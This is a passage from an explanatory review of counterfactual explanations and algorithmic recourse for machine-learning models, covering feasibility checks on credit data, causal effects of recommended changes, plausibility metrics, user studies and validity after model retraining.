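Kothari and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets, with logistic regression, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) and a random forest. They imposed only constraints that apply to everyone. For example, age can't fall, and if an account gets two years older, its owner does too. They then checked the advice from DiCE against the reachable sets. The table gives percentages of refused applicants, for the three models in that order:

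| Dataset | No recourse exists | DiCE gave infeasible advice | DiCE missed existing recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 22.2 / 22.3 / 31.3 | 34.4 / 42.1 / 29.5 | 21.0 / 21.1 / 19.8 |
| German Credit | 7.4 / 7.1 / 28.6 | 16.6 / 23.1 / 24.0 | 0.9 / 0.0 / 3.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6 / 16.5 / 0.2 | 34.6 / 34.7 / 57.7 | 4.7 / 5.0 / 2.3 |

With XGBoost on HELOC, DiCE gave advice to 57.3% of refused applicants, and almost three-quarters of that advice was impossible to follow. With logistic regression on the same data, AR, a method for linear models, recommended changes to 85.9% of refused applicants, although only 77.8% had any recourse. About 8% received advice when no advice could work. When Kothari and colleagues had AR enforce only simple rules, such as whole-number values and features that can't decrease, recourse seemed to exist for about 99% of refused applicants.

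Neither DiCE nor AR uses training examples as its counterfactuals, so these figures don't show how often FACE would fail. A real record can't list someone as both married and single, so using real records rules out one source of infeasible advice. But a real record can easily belong to someone who is only two years older than the applicant and has an account ten years older than hers. The applicant can't match both, because she and her account age at the same rate.

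The results also give lenders a reason to check recourse before choosing a model. On HELOC, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, but the forest left 31.3% of refused applicants without recourse, compared with 22.3% for XGBoost.

The procedure needs features with a limited number of values, so Kothari and colleagues had to group continuous ones into ranges. They recommend it only for flagging models that leave people no way to change a decision. An applicant who passes the check may still face other personal obstacles, such as having nobody to ask for a guarantee.

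### When one change causes another

The constraints in these tests describe fixed links between features, such as the one between the age of an account and the age of its owner. Other links are looser, and Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that most counterfactual methods ignore them and assume a person can change each feature without affecting the rest. If the features do affect each other, a person who follows the advice may not reach the counterfactual.

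Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a simple case. A lender accepts anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. The applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so she is 0.5 short, and a counterfactual method tells her to raise her income to 1.5. Suppose she spends half of every extra dollar she earns. Her spending then rises to 0.75, the difference is only 0.75, and the lender refuses her again. If she spends a share α of any extra income, the raise she needs is

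$$\delta=\frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}$$

For α = 0.5 this is 1, twice what the counterfactual says. If she spends all of any extra income, no raise is enough.

The effect can also work in a person's favour. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The model adds her salary to five times her savings and requires a total of $225,000. Her total is $200,000, so she could qualify with a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. Suppose people save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount. Her savings are $2,500 above 30% of her salary. If she keeps that margin, a raise to $85,000 brings her savings to $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000 and her total to exactly $225,000. A raise of just over $10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the $25,000 raise in the counterfactual.

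Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features listed in a counterfactual will in general lead to it only if those features don't affect any others. The person could hold the others fixed, for instance by refusing to let her spending rise, but that is a further action that takes its own effort. For 50 refused applicants in the German Credit data, advice taken directly from counterfactuals required on average 39% more change than causal advice with logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. These figures come from a formula that adds up the changes a person makes herself. They don't measure real effort, and they assume that the causal model is right.

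Dense data can reflect a link between salary and savings without showing what causes it. People with higher salaries also have higher savings in this example, so a path through dense data would tend to raise both, and might well lead the applicant to about ($85,000, $28,000). But suppose careful parents raise children who both earn more and save more, while salary itself has no effect on savings. The data could look the same, and FACE would then return the same path. Yet a raise to $85,000 would leave the applicant's savings at $25,000 and her total at $210,000, and the bank would refuse her.

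Karimi and colleagues also separate features that can change from features a person can act on. A credit score changes when someone pays off debts, but nobody can set it directly. The training data may contain someone who has a higher score but is otherwise just like the applicant, which makes that counterfactual plausible but doesn't make it feasible.

### Planning when the causes are uncertain

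The thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* compares counterfactual advice to telling a mountaineer which refuge is nearest in a straight line. Better advice would use a topographic map to find the refuge she can reach fastest, which may not be the nearest. A FACE path runs through other people's records, like a route through the places where other climbers are standing. The thesis therefore proposes searching over actions instead of end states, and accounting for the time actions take to have an effect. It argues that ignoring time can make recommendations less fair to disadvantaged groups.

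Causal relationships are hard to identify because different causal models can fit the same data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose data are consistent with either savings reducing debt or debt preventing saving. The action that takes the least effort under each assumption fails under the other. An action that takes slightly more effort, changing both savings and debt directly, works under both.

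Such a safe action may not exist. In an artificial example with 20 features, 20 causal graphs fit the data equally well. When an action had to work under at least 60% of the graphs, Li and colleagues found one for all 100 test cases, but at 90% they found one for only 38. Relaxing the requirement can also make the advice less likely to work. In a simulated benchmark of 1,000 people, the strict version found an action for 341, and it worked for 251 of them (74%). The relaxed version found one for 436, but it worked for only 184 (42%).

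Experiments can settle some of these questions, but not always for an individual. Plečko and colleagues describe two models of a treatment that raises the average score by 1. In the first, each person stays the same distance above or below the average. In the second, people who were above the average end up the same distance below it, and vice versa. If the average starts at 0, a person who scores 0.5 would reach 1.5 under the first model but stay at 0.5 under the second, and only 1.5 is enough for acceptance. Both models predict the same results for any survey or randomised trial because the scores are spread symmetrically around the average.

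### Writing the rules into the search

FACE partly addresses these problems with its transition conditions, the rules that delete forbidden links from the graph. Poyiadzi and colleagues call knowledge of these rules essential if a counterfactual is to be useful. In the three-feature example, a rule that defaults are permanent would remove the link to (0, 0, 0), and FACE would correctly return nothing.

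Even when all the rules are correct, permitted changes can accumulate because FACE checks each link separately. If each step may add up to three years to a person's age, seven steps can add 21. A failed search also doesn't prove that the applicant has no recourse. A reachable set would help with both problems. Kothari and colleagues describe a check on whether the whole change from an applicant to a proposed counterfactual obeys the constraints, and a developer could apply it to FACE's targets.

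*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) builds similar rules into the generation of counterfactuals. It trains an autoencoder to produce them, with penalties for counterfactuals that break constraints, change many features or fall in sparse regions. Experts supply some constraints, for example that age can't fall and that a higher level of education requires a higher age. An algorithm infers others from the data.

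FCx calls a counterfactual feasible if it reaches the desired class and satisfies the stated constraints, so its feasibility judgments are only as good as those constraints. Markou and colleagues give earning a degree in two months as an example of impossible advice, but their education rule requires only that age increase, so it would allow a school leaver to earn a doctorate in a year. The inferred constraints are weaker still. They encourage features to vary together if a causal arrow joins them and independently if none does. But if education raises income and income raises savings, education and savings will vary together without a direct arrow between them, and the inferred constraints would discourage this realistic pattern. They also don't use the direction of the arrows, which matters most for advice.

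### Observing the same people more than once

Repeated records of the same people are a more direct way to learn which changes occur. Asemota and Hooker subtract each person's earlier record from their later one to get a list of observed changes D₁, D₂ and so on. They then score a counterfactual e for a person x by its average distance from the s most similar changes:

$$L(x,e)=\min_{|I|=s}\ \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in I}\bigl\lVert (e-x)-D_i\bigr\rVert$$

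Suppose the bank had observed three customers twice, a year apart. One gained a year in the job and no income, a change of (0, 1). Another gained a year and $2,000, or (0.2, 1). The third changed jobs and gained $10,000 but lost two years of tenure, or (1, −2). With s = 2, the applicant's step from x to r1 scores 0.1, because other people have made nearly the same change. The next step, from r1 to r2, is (1, 1) and scores 0.9, because the only customer who gained $10,000 did so by changing jobs, and nobody gained that much while adding a year of tenure. FACE can't detect this pattern from data collected at a single point in time.

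Asemota and Hooker tested the score on hospital records of the same patients at admission and four hours later. A random forest predicted acute respiratory failure, and DiCE produced ten counterfactuals for each patient with that prediction. When DiCE could alter any of the 1,350 features, 74% of its counterfactuals changed something that had never changed in any patient. About half changed a feature that Asemota and Hooker class as immutable, such as religion or hospital ward. Fewer than a third of patients got any counterfactual that met the plausibility threshold, which corresponds to a change seen in one patient.

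Restricting the changes to vital signs removed the implausible results, but DiCE then found counterfactuals for only 120 of the 229 patients. A feature that stays constant over the four-hour window may still change over a month, so some of the 74% may describe slow changes rather than impossible ones.

They also used the score to guide the search itself on the Adult census data. With an income threshold of $50,000, the share of counterfactuals that changed an immutable feature fell from 84% to 0%, but the share that reached the desired class also fell, from 93% to 53%. This is weaker evidence, because Adult has no repeated records, so they had to simulate the changes. Their simulation never altered marital status, for instance, so the score was bound to discourage changing it. The score favours familiar changes without ruling out others, and one counterfactual aged a man from 37 to 53 even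 though the simulation never added more than ten years.

An observed change may also not be one a person chose or could repeat. Hospital patients, for example, change partly because doctors treat them. Asemota and Hooker warn against recommending a change just because it has happened before, and note that people may change differently once someone starts advising them.

Plečko and colleagues give another reason why before-and-after records can mislead. In their example, a student scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1. Attending office hours would add 1 to her score. A standard causal counterfactual holds everything else fixed, so it predicts a score of 1 and a pass. But only her ability will be the same at the resit, while her sleep and stress will differ. Taking this into account, they calculate that she has a 50% chance of passing if she attends. Under the same equations, she has about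 a 29% chance if she doesn't. If 100 such students attended, about 50 would pass, but about 29 of them would have passed anyway. A lender that tracked only the people who followed its advice would overstate how well the advice works.

Plečko and colleagues' methods estimate these chances from pairs of records taken before and after an action. Without such pairs, the analyst has to try a range of assumptions about how much of a person's unrecorded circumstances will carry over, because a single snapshot can't show this. The pairs come only from people the model refused, and those who act on advice may differ from those who don't. The methods can correct for this if the difference depends only on recorded features. Plečko and colleagues tested them on HELOC data with a simulated second record in each pair, so the methods still need testing on people who have really acted.

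### A better decision without a better outcome

Even advice that a person can follow may change only the model's decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh distinguish between recourse that changes a prediction and recourse that changes the outcome the model is meant to predict, such as whether the borrower repays.

Suppose 90% of customers with a current account repay their loans, compared with 60% of those without one, because organised people are more likely both to open accounts and to repay. A model trained on these customers will favour account holders. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying can open an account in an afternoon and get the loan, but her chance of repaying is still 60%. The bank has made a riskier loan than the model predicted, and she may end up with a default on her record.

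Grounding the counterfactual in a real customer doesn't prevent this. NICE's correctness filter ensures that the customer in the record repaid, but he may have repaid because he is organised, and copying his account doesn't make someone else organised. FACE's preference for dense regions may not prevent it either. Predictions there tend to be more reliable for people who arrived in the usual way, but they may not be for someone who got there by following a counterfactual.

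Whether recourse is desirable depends on the application. Kothari and colleagues note that in content moderation, people should not be able to change a model's decision by altering irrelevant features. An auditor can use the same verification procedure to check whether people can game the model this way.

The opposite failure, in which a person would repay but can't change the decision, can occur even with the most accurate model. Kothari and colleagues construct a case with two features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Neither can go from yes to no. Of the 42 people with both features, 27 default and 15 repay, so the most accurate model refuses all 42, and nothing they do can change that. Lenders usually learn whether people repay only by lending to them. If the bank deploys this model, those 15 will never appear in its later data as customers who repaid,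 so a path method trained on that data can't offer their records as destinations.

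## Plausibility scores and experiments with people

Most researchers judge a counterfactual method by computing how closely its counterfactuals resemble the training data. A few ask people to use or rate the explanations, and researchers rarely follow applicants to find out whether a counterfactual helped them. The computed scores often conflict, and so far they have predicted people's responses poorly.

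### Five common scores

The simplest score is the average distance from a counterfactual x′ to its k nearest training examples, often with k = 5:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x'-x_{(i)}\rVert$$

This score penalises any point in a sparse region, including a real person with an unusual profile. The local outlier factor (LOF) allows for this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Let N(a) be the k nearest neighbours of a, and let d_k(b) be the distance from b to its own kth nearest neighbour. Then

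$$\rho(a)=\Bigl[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b\in N(a)}\max\{d_k(b),\lVert a-b\rVert\}\Bigr]^{-1},\qquad \mathrm{LOF}(a)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b\in N(a)}\frac{\rho(b)}{\rho(a)}$$

Here ρ estimates the local density. A LOF near 1 means that a lies in about as dense a region as its neighbours, and a much larger value means that a is an outlier.

Both scores ignore class unless the researcher limits them to records of the desired class. In the loan data with k = 1, the point e = (3.5, 1) in the accidental pocket has a LOF of exactly 1, because it is no farther from r1 than r1 is from its own nearest neighbour. But r1 is a refused applicant. The accepted customer C has a LOF of 2, so by this score a real customer is more of an outlier than e.

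The third score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder A, ‖x′ − A(x′)‖², which NICE also uses in its plausibility reward. The score depends on how well the autoencoder suits the task. A very flexible one can learn to copy almost any input, so even a strange profile can have a small error.

IM1 and IM2, which come from the developers of CFproto, bring in the class by training extra autoencoders. One of them, A_new, learns only from records of the counterfactual's class, and another, A_old, only from records of the input's original class:

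$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-A_{\text{new}}(x')\rVert^2}{\lVert x'-A_{\text{old}}(x')\rVert^2},\qquad \mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\lVert A_{\text{new}}(x')-A(x')\rVert^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1}$$

Lower values are better for both. Because IM1 is a ratio, a profile with errors of 8 and 10 scores 0.8, while one with errors of 0.1 and 0.1 scores 1. The first profile gets the better score although it resembles neither class. IM2 is low whenever A_new and A agree, even if both rebuild the profile badly, and it also falls when the features have larger values.

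The fifth score is the estimated log density, log p̂(x′), for which higher is better. Furman and colleagues estimate it with a masked autoregressive flow, a type of normalizing flow, so the score is only as accurate as that model. Densities also depend on the units of the features, so the values are not comparable between datasets.

Some researchers use a second classifier instead. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes an oracle score, the share of counterfactuals that both classifiers put in the desired class, because tiny adversarial changes tend to alter only one model's prediction. It concedes that the score may reflect the second classifier more than the first.

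### Four scores, four rankings

Brughmans and colleagues used four of these scores in their comparison of ten algorithms. The table gives the average ranks for the neural network, where 1 is best:

| Algorithm | Five nearest neighbours | Autoencoder error | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, neighbour returned whole | 1.92 | 3.10 | 3.49 | 2.46 |
| What-If Tool | 1.96 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 2.54 |
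| NICE, plausibility | 2.76 | 3.27 | 3.89 | 3.75 |
| NICE, sparsity | 3.86 | 4.07 | 4.31 | 5.28 |
| NICE, proximity | 3.92 | 4.15 | 4.38 | 5.41 |
| GeCo | 5.76 | 6.09 | 5.76 | 5.39 |
| SEDC | 5.82 | 5.31 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| CFproto | 6.02 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.56 |
| Keane and Smyth | 6.45 | 6.66 | 6.06 | 6.40 |
| DiCE | 6.92 | 6.61 | 4.62 | 4.55 |

The two retrieval methods come first on every score, but the order below them changes. DiCE is last on distance to five neighbours, sixth on IM1 and fourth on IM2, where it beats the sparsity version of NICE. CFproto is last on both of the scores that its own developers introduced. (Failed searches again count as the worst result.)

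Brughmans and colleagues also calculated how strongly the ranks on different scores correlate:

| | Autoencoder error | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoder error | | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| IM1 | | | 0.56 |

The distance measures agreed with each other much more closely than the plausibility scores did, so the choice of score matters more for plausibility than for proximity. The moderate figures in the table may still be too high, because a failed search gets the worst rank on all four scores.

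### Why retrieval always scores well

Retrieval's lead is partly circular. If plausibility means closeness to the training data, a method that returns a training example will almost always score well. The example's distance to the data is zero when k = 1, and one of its five distances is zero when k = 5. A training record with data-entry errors gets the same advantage.

The loan data show how much this matters. The table gives the average distance to the two nearest records, first counting a record as its own neighbour and then leaving it out:

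| Point | Own record counted | Own record left out |
|---|---|---|
| e = (3.5, 1), in the pocket | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| (4.6, 1), just over the boundary | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| C = (6, 1) | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| D = (5, 4) | 0.71 | 2.12 |

C and D are the most plausible points by the first calculation because they are in the dataset, and the least plausible by the second because they are unlike the other customers. Neither result shows whether the profiles are realistic.

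Brughmans and colleagues say that retrieved cases score well because they are real, and conclude that retrieval is a valid choice when only plausibility matters. Their benchmark was almost bound to favor retrieved cases. Delaney and colleagues likewise describe the retrieved series that Native Guide starts from as within the distribution by definition. The bias is less direct when an autoencoder does the scoring, but the network may still reconstruct the records it was trained on better than new ones. A fairer test would compare each counterfactual with records that neither the method nor the scoring model had used.

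Methods that optimise a score have a similar advantage when researchers evaluate them on that score. The plausibility version of NICE uses autoencoder error in its reward, so Brughmans and colleagues added the other scores. Despite this advantage, that version ranked slightly behind retrieval on autoencoder error.

### Plausible but unfaithful

A plausible counterfactual can also hide what the model responds to. D, for example, looks sensible but gives a developer no hint of the pocket.

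*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. Three methods were used to turn an image of a nine into a seven. Wachter's method returned an image almost identical to the original, and a method that minimises the model's uncertainty returned what looks like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent space of an autoencoder, returned a believable seven. The network classified all three images as sevens with high confidence. The third image looks better because the autoencoder has learned what sevens look like, so its plausibility is not evidence that the classifier has learned this too.

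They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from p(x | y⁺), the true distribution of inputs in the target class y⁺. It is faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution that the model with weights θ has learned for that class. To sample from the second distribution, they use the classifier's logits, the raw scores it computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. The energy E_θ(x | y⁺) is minus the logit of the target class. Starting from a random input, the program repeats the step

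$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon_j r_j$$

where ε_j sets the step size and r_j is random noise. The steps lead towards inputs with a high target logit, while the noise keeps the samples varied. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from a counterfactual to these samples. Implausibility is its average distance to a sample of real records from the target class.

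Their method, ECCCo, looks for the x′ that minimises

$$L(x',y^+)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{cost}(x')+\lambda_2\,E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are a prediction loss and a distance penalty, as in Wachter's method. The third favours low energy. The last uses conformal prediction to penalise uncertainty. Conformal prediction uses held-out records to work out which labels are reasonable for an input, and the penalty is higher if both "accept" and "refuse" are reasonable for x′. ECCCo uses no separate model of the data, so its counterfactuals should be plausible only if the classifier has learned realistic patterns.

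Altmeyer and colleagues compared it with other methods on several image and tabular datasets. These are the results for California Housing, with lower values better:

| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
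| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

With ensembles of ordinary networks, ECCCo's unfaithfulness score was about 9% lower than that of Wachter's method, but its implausibility score was 72% higher. With ensembles of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them, ECCCo beat Wachter's method on both measures. Altmeyer and colleagues see this pattern as a strength, because an implausible counterfactual shows the developer that the model has learned something unrealistic. But with the joint energy models, REVISE, which uses a separate model of the data, was just as faithful as ECCCo and more plausible, so using a separate model does not always make counterfactuals less faithful.

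The test of faithfulness is also partly circular, since ECCCo minimises the same energy that guides the samples. A model's predictions also do not determine its energy. Logits of 2 for "accept" and 1 for "refuse" give a 73% chance of acceptance, and so do logits of 7 and 6, but the energies for acceptance are −2 and −7. Two models could therefore make identical predictions for every applicant but differ in which counterfactuals count as faithful, if the amount added to both logits varied between inputs.

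Minimising energy can also move a counterfactual far from the data. In a logistic regression that favours high incomes, the energy keeps falling as income rises, so the search may go well beyond any real salary unless the distance penalty stops it. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots in this way. They did not apply ECCCo to decision trees because the faithfulness measure requires gradients.

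### Training a model to have plausible counterfactuals

If implausible counterfactuals are the model's fault, a developer can try to fix the model. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, do this by generating counterfactuals while the model is still learning. In each round, the program takes some training records, picks a random target class for each, and searches for counterfactuals. It pairs each finished counterfactual x′ with a real record x⁺ from the target class and adjusts the weights to reduce

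$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_{\text{div}}\bigl[E_\theta(x^+\mid y^+)-E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)\bigr]+\lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second lowers the energy at the real record and raises it at the counterfactual. If a search on the loan data ended in the pocket, the second term would reduce the logit for acceptance at e and increase it at C or D. Over many rounds, this should remove the pocket. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two effects balance out. The third term trains the model to keep the original class for points from early in each search, before any feature has changed much. The last term stops the energies from growing too large.

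The program can also protect features that people can't change, such as age. Before comparing a counterfactual with a real record, it sets both to the same age, so the model can make its counterfactuals realistic only by changing other features.

The researchers compared this training with ordinary training of the same network on nine datasets, four of them artificial. The table shows the changes on the real ones, where a negative figure is an improvement in the first three columns:

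| Dataset | Average distance to target class | Mismatch with target class | Cost with features protected | Valid counterfactuals, ordinary / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | no clear change | −34% | no clear change | 99% / 68% |
| California Housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 100% / 100% |
| Credit Default | −10% | −50% | +18% | 100% / 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | 100% / 94% |
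| MNIST | −6% | no clear change | +35% | 100% / 100% |

The mismatch in the second column is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the counterfactuals as a group with real records and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is the more informative of the two plausibility measures because the average distance to a class can be lower for a point in empty space than for a point within the class. If a class forms a circle of radius 1, the average distance to the class is 1 from the empty centre but 4/π, or about 1.27, from a point on the circle. The paper's headline improvement of up to 90% is in the mismatch on an artificial dataset of concentric circles. The gains on the tabular data are smaller but mostly still substantial.

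The plausibility figures cover only valid counterfactuals. On Adult and Credit Default, the search found none for more than a quarter of inputs after the new training, so some of the apparent improvement may come from dropping the hardest cases. According to the paper, longer searches can find valid counterfactuals for some of these inputs.

The new models were also much more resistant to adversarial attacks. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. The new training method also worked when used only for the second half of training, so a bank may not have to retrain from scratch. But it would still end up with a different model, whose counterfactuals would not explain decisions the old one already made.

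### Learning in an invented world

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) most directly tests whether people benefit from real training examples. Players of an online game fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one. After every second round, the game showed players which choices would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw only counterfactuals from the training data.

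The hidden rule was hard to guess. The pack's growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if players also chose one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Kuhl and colleagues expected the training examples to help more, because they would give players a better picture of the data.

The opposite happened, as the packs of the closest-counterfactual group grew faster. The groups differed significantly in the last two of the 12 rounds, with effect sizes of d = 0.69 and d = 1.10, where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations and 0.8 is conventionally large. The average difference over the whole game was not significant. Each round's growth multiplied the existing pack, so the late gap partly reflects earlier choices. The analysis covered 74 of the 100 people recruited, after careless players were excluded. These exclusions were uneven,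 with 10 players removed from the closest-counterfactual group and 16 from the other.

The group with the larger packs did not show better explicit knowledge of which plants mattered. When players judged this for each of the five plants, the closest group got 2.9 right on average and the training-example group got 3.2, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The difference between the two groups was not significant. They also rated the feedback's helpfulness almost equally, at 3.7 and 3.6 out of 5.

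Kuhl and colleagues suggest that smaller changes were easier to learn from, and that players with no knowledge of the alien world had no reason to find one diet more plausible than another. They also built their data from every possible combination in equal numbers and drew the training examples at random, so a diet missing from the training data was just as realistic as one in it. The game therefore shows the disadvantage of more distant counterfactuals, but it could not show any benefit from more realistic ones. A loan applicant who knows that nobody starts a job at age ten might benefit from a realistic example in a way these players could not.

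### How people correct images

People behave differently with things they recognise. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked 42 computer science students to edit 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, so that the network would label them correctly. They then ran four counterfactual methods on the same images. The students changed the images significantly more than three of the methods did, including Wachter's. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes, and their edits were smaller than the other students' but still larger than those of the three methods.

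The students' edited digits looked like good examples of the correct class. The network gave them an average probability of 0.94 for the correct digit, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the four methods. In a pilot with five people and 30 sketches of everyday objects, participants added meaningful parts, such as rotor blades on a helicopter that the network had misclassified as a mushroom.

The plausibility scores for the same digits were much less consistent. IM1 ranged only from 0.98 for the students to 1.04 for REVISE. On a version of LOF in which higher is better, REVISE scored 0.32 and the students 0.06, although the network had given REVISE's images the lowest probability. A benchmark that used LOF alone would have rated REVISE's digits well above the students'.

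These results concern what people produce, which may differ from what helps them understand a model. The students knew the correct answer, and completing a badly written five is a natural way to correct it. Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' edits of each image before comparing them with the methods' edits. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so it may make the human versions look more typical of their class. It can't explain the larger changes, because the averaged edit can't be larger than the average size of the individual edits.

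An earlier experiment they review came closer to testing retrieval. Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw common objects for a classifier and showed them similar drawings, either from the same class or from other classes. When the classifier was wrong, examples from the same class improved people's ratings of how well they understood it, but examples from other classes, which are similar to nearest unlike neighbours, did not. The examples from other classes may have confused participants because they could come from several classes at once.

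### What people prefer

Most other studies measure satisfaction rather than learning. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people who received counterfactual explanations rated their satisfaction at 27.8 on average, compared with 22.8 for people who received causal ones (d = 0.76). The advantage over a plain description was marginal. This supports the use of counterfactuals in general but does not show whether people prefer real cases to invented ones. A study by Förster and colleagues provides some evidence on that question. Delaney and colleagues report that its participants found counterfactuals from a newer method more typical, realistic and suitable than those from Wachter's.

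*Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a larger set of ratings, in which 206 people scored 30 counterfactual scenarios for overall satisfaction and seven qualities, including feasibility, trust and completeness. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses these ratings and reports that, even without feasibility and trust, the other qualities explain 58% of the variation in satisfaction. More complex explanations were not necessarily less satisfying. But nearly all the ratings rose and fell together, possibly because people who liked an explanation gave it high marks for everything. The analysis also predicts one human judgement from others, so it doesn't show that a computed score could replace human ratings.

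Closeness appears to matter to people who have to choose an action, though only moderately. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot survey with 20 scenarios that compared ordinary distance with a version that gives each feature a fixed weight. Participants chose the option that was closer by ordinary distance about 63% of the time. The paper concludes that distance and sparsity don't capture people's preferences well enough, and that the fixed weights probably didn't match what individual participants cared about.

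*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compares computed scores with people's ratings. Its 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals about edible mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and satisfaction, with about 24 people rating each one. The researchers combined these ratings into an overall score. Six of the seven automated measures, including distance to the five nearest training examples, had correlations with that score between −0.1 and 0.1. Combinations of measures did not reliably predict the ratings either.

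The results also varied by topic. For mushrooms, distance from the data and the size of the change had moderate to strong negative correlations (−0.38 to −0.64) with several ratings. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. The researchers take the mushroom results to mean that people preferred smaller changes. However, the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so this interpretation is correct only if they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations.

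The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, so it could reliably detect only large effects. All the counterfactuals came from one method, CFproto, and may have been too similar in plausibility for differences to show. The participants were members of the public, the study did not test their medical knowledge, and none of the cases was their own. Someone deciding how to respond to a refused loan may care more about whether a change is possible than these participants did.

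The trust score was the only measure with a significant overall correlation with people's ratings, at 0.31. It divides a counterfactual's distance to the nearest training examples of any other class by its distance to those of its predicted class. On the loan data, using one neighbour from each class, the pocket point e scores 1.12/2.5, or about 0.45, while (4.6, 1) scores 1.89/1.4, or about 1.35. The trust score therefore detects a fault that LOF misses, but it accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the ratings.

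## Whether grounded counterfactuals stay valid after retraining

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant at x = (3, 1) that it would have accepted her with an income of $46,000. A year later she earns that much and applies again, but the bank has since retrained its model on new records. The threshold has risen from $45,000 to $47,000, so the bank refuses her again. If the bank had shown her C, who earns $60,000, she would have had to raise her income by much more, but the new model would have accepted her once she matched C.

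Removing even one training record can make counterfactuals invalid after retraining. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) retrained XGBoost models on the German Credit data after dropping a single record. Only about 73% of the counterfactuals from two methods that look for the closest counterfactual stayed valid, compared with 84.4% for FACE and 92.5% for retrieval of the nearest unlike neighbour. FACE and nearest-neighbour retrieval both return real records, but later tests show that their advantage depends on which records a method picks and on how the model changes.

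### The argument from well-populated regions

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Accurate models tend to agree where there are many records, because a model that disagreed there would make more errors, but they can differ freely where there are none. The accidental pocket around e = (3.5, 1) is an extreme case, since nothing in the data would make a retrained model reproduce it. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, therefore argue that counterfactuals supported by data should be more likely than the closest ones to stay valid when the model changes.

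They also prove a bound, which is about cost. Let f and g be the scores of two models that accept an applicant when the score is positive, and let c*(f, g) be the size of the smallest change that makes both accept. The main assumption is that an applicant with a small shortfall in score is never far from acceptance:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,\ \text{both accept})\le\alpha\,\max\{0,-f(x),-g(x)\}^{\gamma}$$

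for some α > 0 and γ between 0 and 1, with matching conditions for the other combinations of decisions. For γ = 1, the bound has the form

$$\mathbb E[c^*(f,g)]\le\alpha\bigl(2R_fm_f+2R_gm_g+T_f+T_g+\mathbb E\lvert f(x)-g(x)\rvert\bigr)$$

The averages include everyone whom at least one model refuses. R_f is the risk of f among the people it refuses, m_f is its largest shortfall among them, and T_f combines its average cost for people it refuses correctly with its average cost for people it refuses incorrectly. The last term measures how much the models disagree.

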